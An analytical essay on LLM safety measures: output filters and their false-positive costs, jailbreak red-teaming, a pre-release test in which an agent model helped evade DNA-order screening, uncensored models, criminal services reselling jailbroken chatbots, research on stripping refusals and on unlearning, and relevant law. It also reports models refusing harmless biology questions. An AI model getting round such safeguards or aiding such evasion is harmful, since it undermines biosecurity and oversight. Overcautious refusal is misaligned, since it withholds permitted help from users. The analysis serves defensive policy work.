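### What LLM firewalls do, and what they cost

An LLM firewall usually works in two stages. First, a separate program, often a smaller language model trained on examples of allowed and forbidden text, scores the user's message and blocks it if the score is above a threshold. Otherwise the chatbot starts to answer, and a second filter scores the answer and can stop it. The second filter helps because a disguised request can look harmless even when the answer looks harmful. Filters also need to read earlier messages, since a user can spread a harmful request over several turns.

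Timm and colleagues warn that disguised text often gets past filters of this kind, so they recommend more layers of defense. A company can monitor the model's hidden reasoning, which may reveal a harmful plan before the answer does. It can also monitor the numbers the model computes internally, which are often harder to disguise than words.

The main drawback of filtering is that it blocks people with innocent questions. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 99 percent of harmful requests but wrongly blocks 1 percent of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it would stop 99 harmful ones and 9,999 harmless ones. Lowering the filter's threshold would catch more harmful requests but also block more harmless ones.

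SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) measured, without jailbreaks, how often models refused hazardous biology questions and how often they answered harmless or borderline ones. In late October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused about 99 percent of the hazardous questions but answered only 37 percent of the harmless or borderline ones. A week later it answered 57 percent of the latter, and its refusals of hazardous questions had barely changed. Evidently, many of the earlier refusals had added little safety. Anthropic had already cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85 percent in August, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. FAR.AI's July result for Fable 5 therefore applies to a stricter version than the one people used afterwards.

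Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) scores models on harmful and harmless requests together, because otherwise a chatbot that refused everything would rank first.

Filters also use computing power on every message, including the great majority that are harmless. Very roughly, a filter that reads the whole conversation and is a tenth the size of the chatbot adds a tenth to the computing power needed. Monitoring the chatbot's internal numbers takes less, because the chatbot has already calculated them.

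On this evidence, filters are the most valuable of the paper's proposals for hosted models. Timm and colleagues link the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences, which Anthropic began deploying in May 2025 and OpenAI in July. This doesn't prove that filters caused the improvement, since both companies also improved their models' training. The evidence also concerns filters that companies built around their own models, so we can learn little from it about off-the-shelf products such as Granite Guardian or Llama Guard, which Fire and colleagues name.

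### Red teaming before and after release

Filters improve when people keep attacking them. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, British and American government testers found universal jailbreaks that got past several versions of Anthropic's filters, and the company changed the filters' design as a result.

A more recent case shows why companies need both filters and trained refusals. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test in which an AI agent is asked to get round the safety checks that companies run on DNA orders. With OpenAI's filters switched off, an early version of Astra refused only 2.1 percent of the requests, whereas earlier models had refused all of them. The filters blocked every request when they were on, so testing with them on would not have revealed the fault. After SecureBio reported it, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every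 request without the filters.

OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to search for jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, Forkast reports, which would take a single chip about 80 years. Outside testers can do useful work with far less computing, but they need early access, and they need a version with the filters off to test for faults like Astra's.

Fire and colleagues were right to ask for continuous testing, because companies change safeguards after release and don't always make them stronger. SecureBio found that Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on hazardous biology questions rose from 46 to 74 percent, apparently because Google had added or tightened an outer filter. Grok 4.7's rate fell from 88.5 percent in early October 2026 to about 80 percent a month later.

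## How much danger models without safeguards add, and what could reduce it

Companies can keep testing and repairing the chatbots they run, but nobody can do that for a copy of a model on a stranger's computer. Fire and colleagues therefore also warn about dark LLMs, which are models built without safeguards or stripped of them. They offer little evidence for this warning. Their experiment tested chatbots that had safeguards, and they cite two web articles, from 2023 and 2024, for WormGPT and FraudGPT. Their figure of 15,800 models covers all LLMs on sharing sites, not just dark ones.

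Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) later counted uncensored models more directly in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*. They traced how 17,104 models on Hugging Face descended from one another and classified 11,598 of them as uncensored. They checked 84 of these at random and found no mistakes, so the true error rate is probably below 4 percent. But their category includes base models that were never trained to refuse requests, and developers build ordinary products from such models. One of them, Mistral-7B-v0.1, has over 19 million downloads.

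Using a narrower definition, the security company ThreatDown found 6,644 models in July 2026 that their uploaders had labelled "uncensored", "unfiltered" or something similar, according to SiliconANGLE. People and programs downloaded these models more than 22 million times in 30 days. Download counts don't measure how many people used the models, let alone how many used them for crime, but anyone who wants a model without safeguards can clearly find one.

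### What criminal services sell

WormGPT and FraudGPT, the two products that the Ben-Gurion paper names, were poor examples of a powerful criminal model. Krebs on Security (2023) reported that WormGPT's creator, a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer, was already adding restrictions by August 2023. FraudGPT may not have existed in usable form. When the research group Cisco Talos tried to buy access, the seller supplied a login that didn't work and then asked for cryptocurrency to fix it, according to the group's *Cybercriminal abuse of large language models* (2025). Other buyers had lost money the same way, so at least some of the advertising that alarmed people was part of a scam that targeted criminals.

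Sellers kept using the WormGPT name after the original product was gone. Researchers at Cato Networks examined versions on sale in 2025 and found that the sellers had adapted existing models, according to The Record's *"WormGPT" for sale on dark web in 2025*. According to Trend Micro's *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, by the end of that year most of the market consisted of services that resold jailbroken commercial chatbots.

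Kriminal, which costs between $12.99 and $99 a month, is a well-documented case. ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* (2026) shows that it is a jailbreak of someone else's product, which its sellers deny. The website's code lists Grok as the main model, next to the page where the operators top up their account. The chatbot also named Grok when the researchers asked. Todd's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* treats this as independent confirmation, but a chatbot's account of itself is weak evidence, and this one named a newer version of Grok than the code did. The code also lists Anthropic's Claude, but nothing else confirms that link.

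In August 2026, the security company Sophos found a service called Luciferus advertised on a hacking forum as a 120-billion-parameter model that its makers had built themselves. Markovic (2026), in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude*, reports that Sophos could verify none of the seller's claims and suspected, with low confidence, that Luciferus runs on Qwen, an open-weight model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. The service is priced at $35 to $75 a month on the forum and $22 to about $47 on its own website. Using the cheapest plan, Sophos requested a simple program for controlling someone else's computer, and the service supplied source code with an explanation in Russian instead of refusing. The researchers didn't run the code, so they didn't establish whether it works.

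Investigators have found altered open-weight models and resold access to commercial chatbots, but no confirmed case of a criminal group training its own capable model. This is unsurprising, since training one takes scarce expertise and a lot of computing power, and the alternatives are cheap.

The two kinds of service also differ in how easy they are to stop. A reseller depends on its suppliers, any of which can close its account. ThreatDown warns that each supplier sees only its own part of the business, so shutting down a reseller takes a dozen separate complaints. If Sophos is right about Luciferus, no chatbot company can patch it. But Luciferus still has a website, a seller and customers who pay every month, so police have more to investigate than they would with a file on a private laptop.

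These services are not necessarily good, either. *AI's Criminal Underground Revealed* summarises an earlier academic study that found their output mostly performed poorly, although one earned more than $28,000 in two months. Better open-weight models have since appeared, so the study may understate how well such services work now.

### What changes when someone removes the safeguards

Halloran (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*, measured what happens to a model's abilities when its safeguards go. Halloran took six open-weight models from the Qwen and Llama families, with between 4 and 14 billion parameters, three of them trained to reason at length before answering. He stripped each one in two ways, by retraining it and by editing its parameters directly. These are the averages across the six models:

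| Measure | Unmodified | Retrained | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused (323 requests) | 74% | 31% | 32% |
| Cyberattack requests answered helpfully (1,000 requests) | 82% | 87% | 92% |
| Success at jailbreaking two other small models | 56% | 53% | 67% |
| Summaries containing factual errors | 34% | 76% | 33% |
| Loss of general ability | n/a | 13.4% | 2.2% |

Retraining and editing the models both cut refusals by more than half. The retrained models also became much less reliable, with errors in over three quarters of their summaries. The edited models kept nearly all their ability, losing much less than Claude Haiku 4.5 did when Zhu and colleagues jailbroke it, though the two teams used different tests.

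The row on cyberattacks matters most for the Ben-Gurion argument. The unmodified models helped with 59 to 98 percent of the cyberattack requests, and editing raised that rate by less than four percentage points in four of the six models. Llama-3.1-8B refused 98.4 percent of the general harmful requests but helped with 98.1 percent of the cyberattack requests. Its safeguards barely covered hacking, so an attacker gained almost nothing by removing them. At least with small models like these, the danger of hacking comes mostly from the model's ordinary abilities, so a count of "uncensored" models misses much of it.

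Halloran's results also weakly support the warning that attackers can use one model to jailbreak another. Edited models did this somewhat better than unmodified ones, but each had up to 20 attempts per request, and the targets were models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which are much easier to attack than a flagship chatbot behind several filters.

Model size also weakens the claim that these abilities will reach anyone with a laptop or a phone. A model with 14 billion parameters, compressed to four bits per parameter, takes up about 7 gigabytes, which a good laptop can hold. One with 120 billion takes up about 60 gigabytes, and the strongest open-weight models are several times larger still. Cisco Talos cited the cost of hardware as one reason many criminals preferred to abuse commercial chatbots. Criminals can rent servers or subscribe to something like Luciferus, but then they depend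 on a supplier again.

### What attackers use in practice

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency linked the low cost of these attacks to freely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". (An API lets programs use a hosted model.) The software, originally meant for red teaming, lets an AI agent look for weaknesses on its own, faster and more exhaustively than a person.

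The NCSC said the attacks exploited no new weaknesses and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were also noisy, which makes them easy to detect for now. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) similarly argues that criminals mostly use AI to speed up routine work such as drafting phishing messages. But doing familiar things faster can still cause a lot of damage. An organisation that left a password exposed for years without consequences may now lose its data within minutes.

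The NCSC's account doesn't separate open models from resold access, and nobody seems to know which route is more common. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!*, analysed logs from attackers' own computers and found them using mainstream tools such as Claude Code and Gemini, but the logs came from computers running those tools. Anthropic publishes data on misuse of its own models only, and the law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that the most capable attackers may choose open models to avoid being watched.

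Most criminals can use either a model stripped of its safeguards or a jailbroken hosted one, so the danger that stripped models add depends on how hard it is to misuse hosted models. While attackers can find a reusable jailbreak for Grok as easily as FAR.AI did, cutting off access to open models would lead many of them to buy jailbroken access from resellers instead. Open models could add the most danger in biological weapons, because the best hosted chatbots now guard that subject heavily and a capable model without safeguards would let people avoid those protections.

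Some harms don't require a capable model. A small model that gets chemistry wrong can still produce harmful sexual content. Lin and colleagues found 52 web applications running on uncensored models, many of them for erotic role-play, and some of the material involved children.

### Whether a release can be undone

Fire and colleagues are right that nobody can recall saved copies, and those copies do spread. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the uncensored models on Hugging Face had reached at least one of five other leading platforms. Removing a few popular files would still inconvenience many casual users, because downloads are concentrated, with 25 of the 11,598 models passing a million each. A determined criminal would find another copy. Hugging Face can delete a model from its own site, but it acts only when users report one.

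Time also helps, because a saved copy doesn't improve and open-weight models trail the best hosted ones by some months. Lawfare describes an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model released in late January 2026, about two months after Anthropic's Opus 4.5. Kimi was competitive on structured cybersecurity tasks but worse at finding and exploiting new vulnerabilities. The UK's AI Security Institute has since warned that open models could soon approach the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber, according to MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*.

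Because open models lag behind the best ones, defenders have time to use the best models to fix weaknesses before attackers have equally good models without safeguards. The lag also limits what a company can achieve by guarding its own chatbot. If an open model reaches the same ability eight months later, and someone removes its safeguards within days, the company's safeguards have delayed attackers by about eight months.

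The NCSC has treated progress in the most advanced AI models as a serious problem in its own right. In December 2026 it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, a week after a post in which it called the attacks it had seen familiar. The earlier post describes what attackers had done by November, so it is a poor guide to what they will do once open models catch up with the most advanced ones.

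There is also a good case for open release. LRQA reports that when hackers broke into Hugging Face, its staff could not use hosted models to analyse the attack, so they ran the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own machines. The model had few restrictions on security work, and no internal data left the network. LRQA notes that Hugging Face has an interest in promoting such models. Still, filters on hosted chatbots do block some legitimate security work, and a hospital or a bank might have the same need for privacy. Open release also helps safety research, since Halloran needed access to the models' parameters to run his experiment. These benefits don't mean that every model should be open, but a ban would deprive defenders of useful tools without removing the copies attackers already have.

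### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

If a model can't be recalled after release, it makes sense to worry about what it learns beforehand. Fire and colleagues trace jailbreaks to "dark" training data. Curating that data probably wouldn't stop jailbreaks, but it would limit what they expose, because even a model that has lost all its refusals might be unable to supply harmful instructions that were never in its training data.

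*Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues, is the best test of curating training data for open-weight models. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, filtering out text related to biological threats for some of them. The filtered models had much less knowledge of the subject and showed no loss of ability elsewhere. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the computation used in training.

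The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by training them further on biothreat-related text. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words), very roughly two thousand books. Safeguards added after training usually fail within a few dozen steps. Someone who can assemble that much specialist text is very different from the casual user whom the Ben-Gurion team worries about.

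However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information when the researchers supplied it in the prompt. This counts against the idea that "dark" data causes jailbreaks, since the models lacked the knowledge but were not especially likely to refuse to use it. It also limits the protection that filtering provides, because people can connect a downloaded model to a search engine.

Rokach's remark about models that "connect the dots" also suggests a limit to curating training data, because filtering out every harmless fragment a model might combine would remove much of chemistry. *Deep Ignorance* doesn't settle how much a model could reconstruct, because its models were small and its prompts supplied the relevant information directly. Filtering will probably protect less as models improve, though reconstructing a laboratory procedure from general principles is still much harder than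 remembering one.

Curating training data also works better for some subjects than others. Much of the knowledge behind biological weapons is in specialist literature that few people need. But fraud depends on persuasive writing, and hacking depends on knowing how computers work, so removing the material that teaches either skill would make the model much less useful for everyone else. Insider trading is covered in standard textbooks on securities law. Curation would help very little with most of the examples in the Ben-Gurion paper.

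### Removing knowledge afterwards

Machine unlearning would be more convenient than filtering training data, because a developer could apply it to a finished model. So far, though, the methods tend to hide knowledge more than remove it. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger retrained "unlearned" models on some of the facts they had lost and then asked about other lost facts. The models recovered 88 percent of their earlier accuracy, even though the retraining had not included the answers. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Zora Che, Stephen Casper and colleagues found that 16 steps of further training could undo leading unlearning methods. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood 10,000 steps, which is a strong reason to prefer filtering for any model whose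 parameters the developer intends to publish.

A more robust unlearning method exists, but it needs far more computing power. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), by Bruce Lee and colleagues, describes training a partly scrambled copy of a model to imitate the version that had unlearned something. The result was about as robust as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and used 60 to 80 percent as much computing power. The method therefore loses most of the appeal of unlearning, which was to avoid training the model again.

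Fire and colleagues' own point about irreversibility limits what unlearning can do for open-weight models already released, because a developer can publish a cleaned version but can't make anyone delete the old one. Unlearning is more promising for hosted models, since outsiders usually can't retrain them, but companies still have to watch the services that let customers customise them. Halloran cites earlier work in which researchers retrained GPT-4o through such a service and cut its refusals by as much as 95.8 percent.

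### Weapons, explosives guides and the law

The last proposal compares unaligned LLMs to two quite different things, "unlicensed weaponry or explosives guides". Licensing works for guns because each gun is a physical object that someone has to make, sell and store, and that the police can seize. A model is a file that anyone can copy for almost nothing, and most of its uses are lawful. Licensing might work for the few companies able to train a powerful model, but it can't do much about the millions of people who already have one.

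An explosives guide is a closer match because it is also information people can copy. The law often judges such guides by intent. US federal law makes it a crime to teach someone to make a bomb while intending or knowing that the student will use it for a violent federal crime, but it doesn't ban every book on the subject. A similar rule for models would cover the sellers of Luciferus and Kriminal, who advertise to criminals, and spare a researcher like Halloran. But it would also miss someone who uploads a model with its safeguards removed and states no purpose.

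Age limits work better on websites than on downloadable models. A government can require them of websites with accounts and payments, and a teenager is more likely to use a website than to set up a large model at home. A limit on who may download a model file is easy to evade once another site hosts the file.

Current law places few duties on people who release open-weight models, and neither the European Union's AI Act nor California's 2025 law on frontier AI bans publishing a model's parameters. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025, require developers to publish a summary of their training data and have a copyright policy, but exempt most free and open models from other documentation requirements. The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers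 of those models must test them adversarially, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, even if the parameters are public. The California law requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents.

A person who removes a model's safeguards has even fewer obligations. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that. The rules therefore apply to Meta or Alibaba when they release a large model, but mostly not to someone who then uploads an uncensored version.
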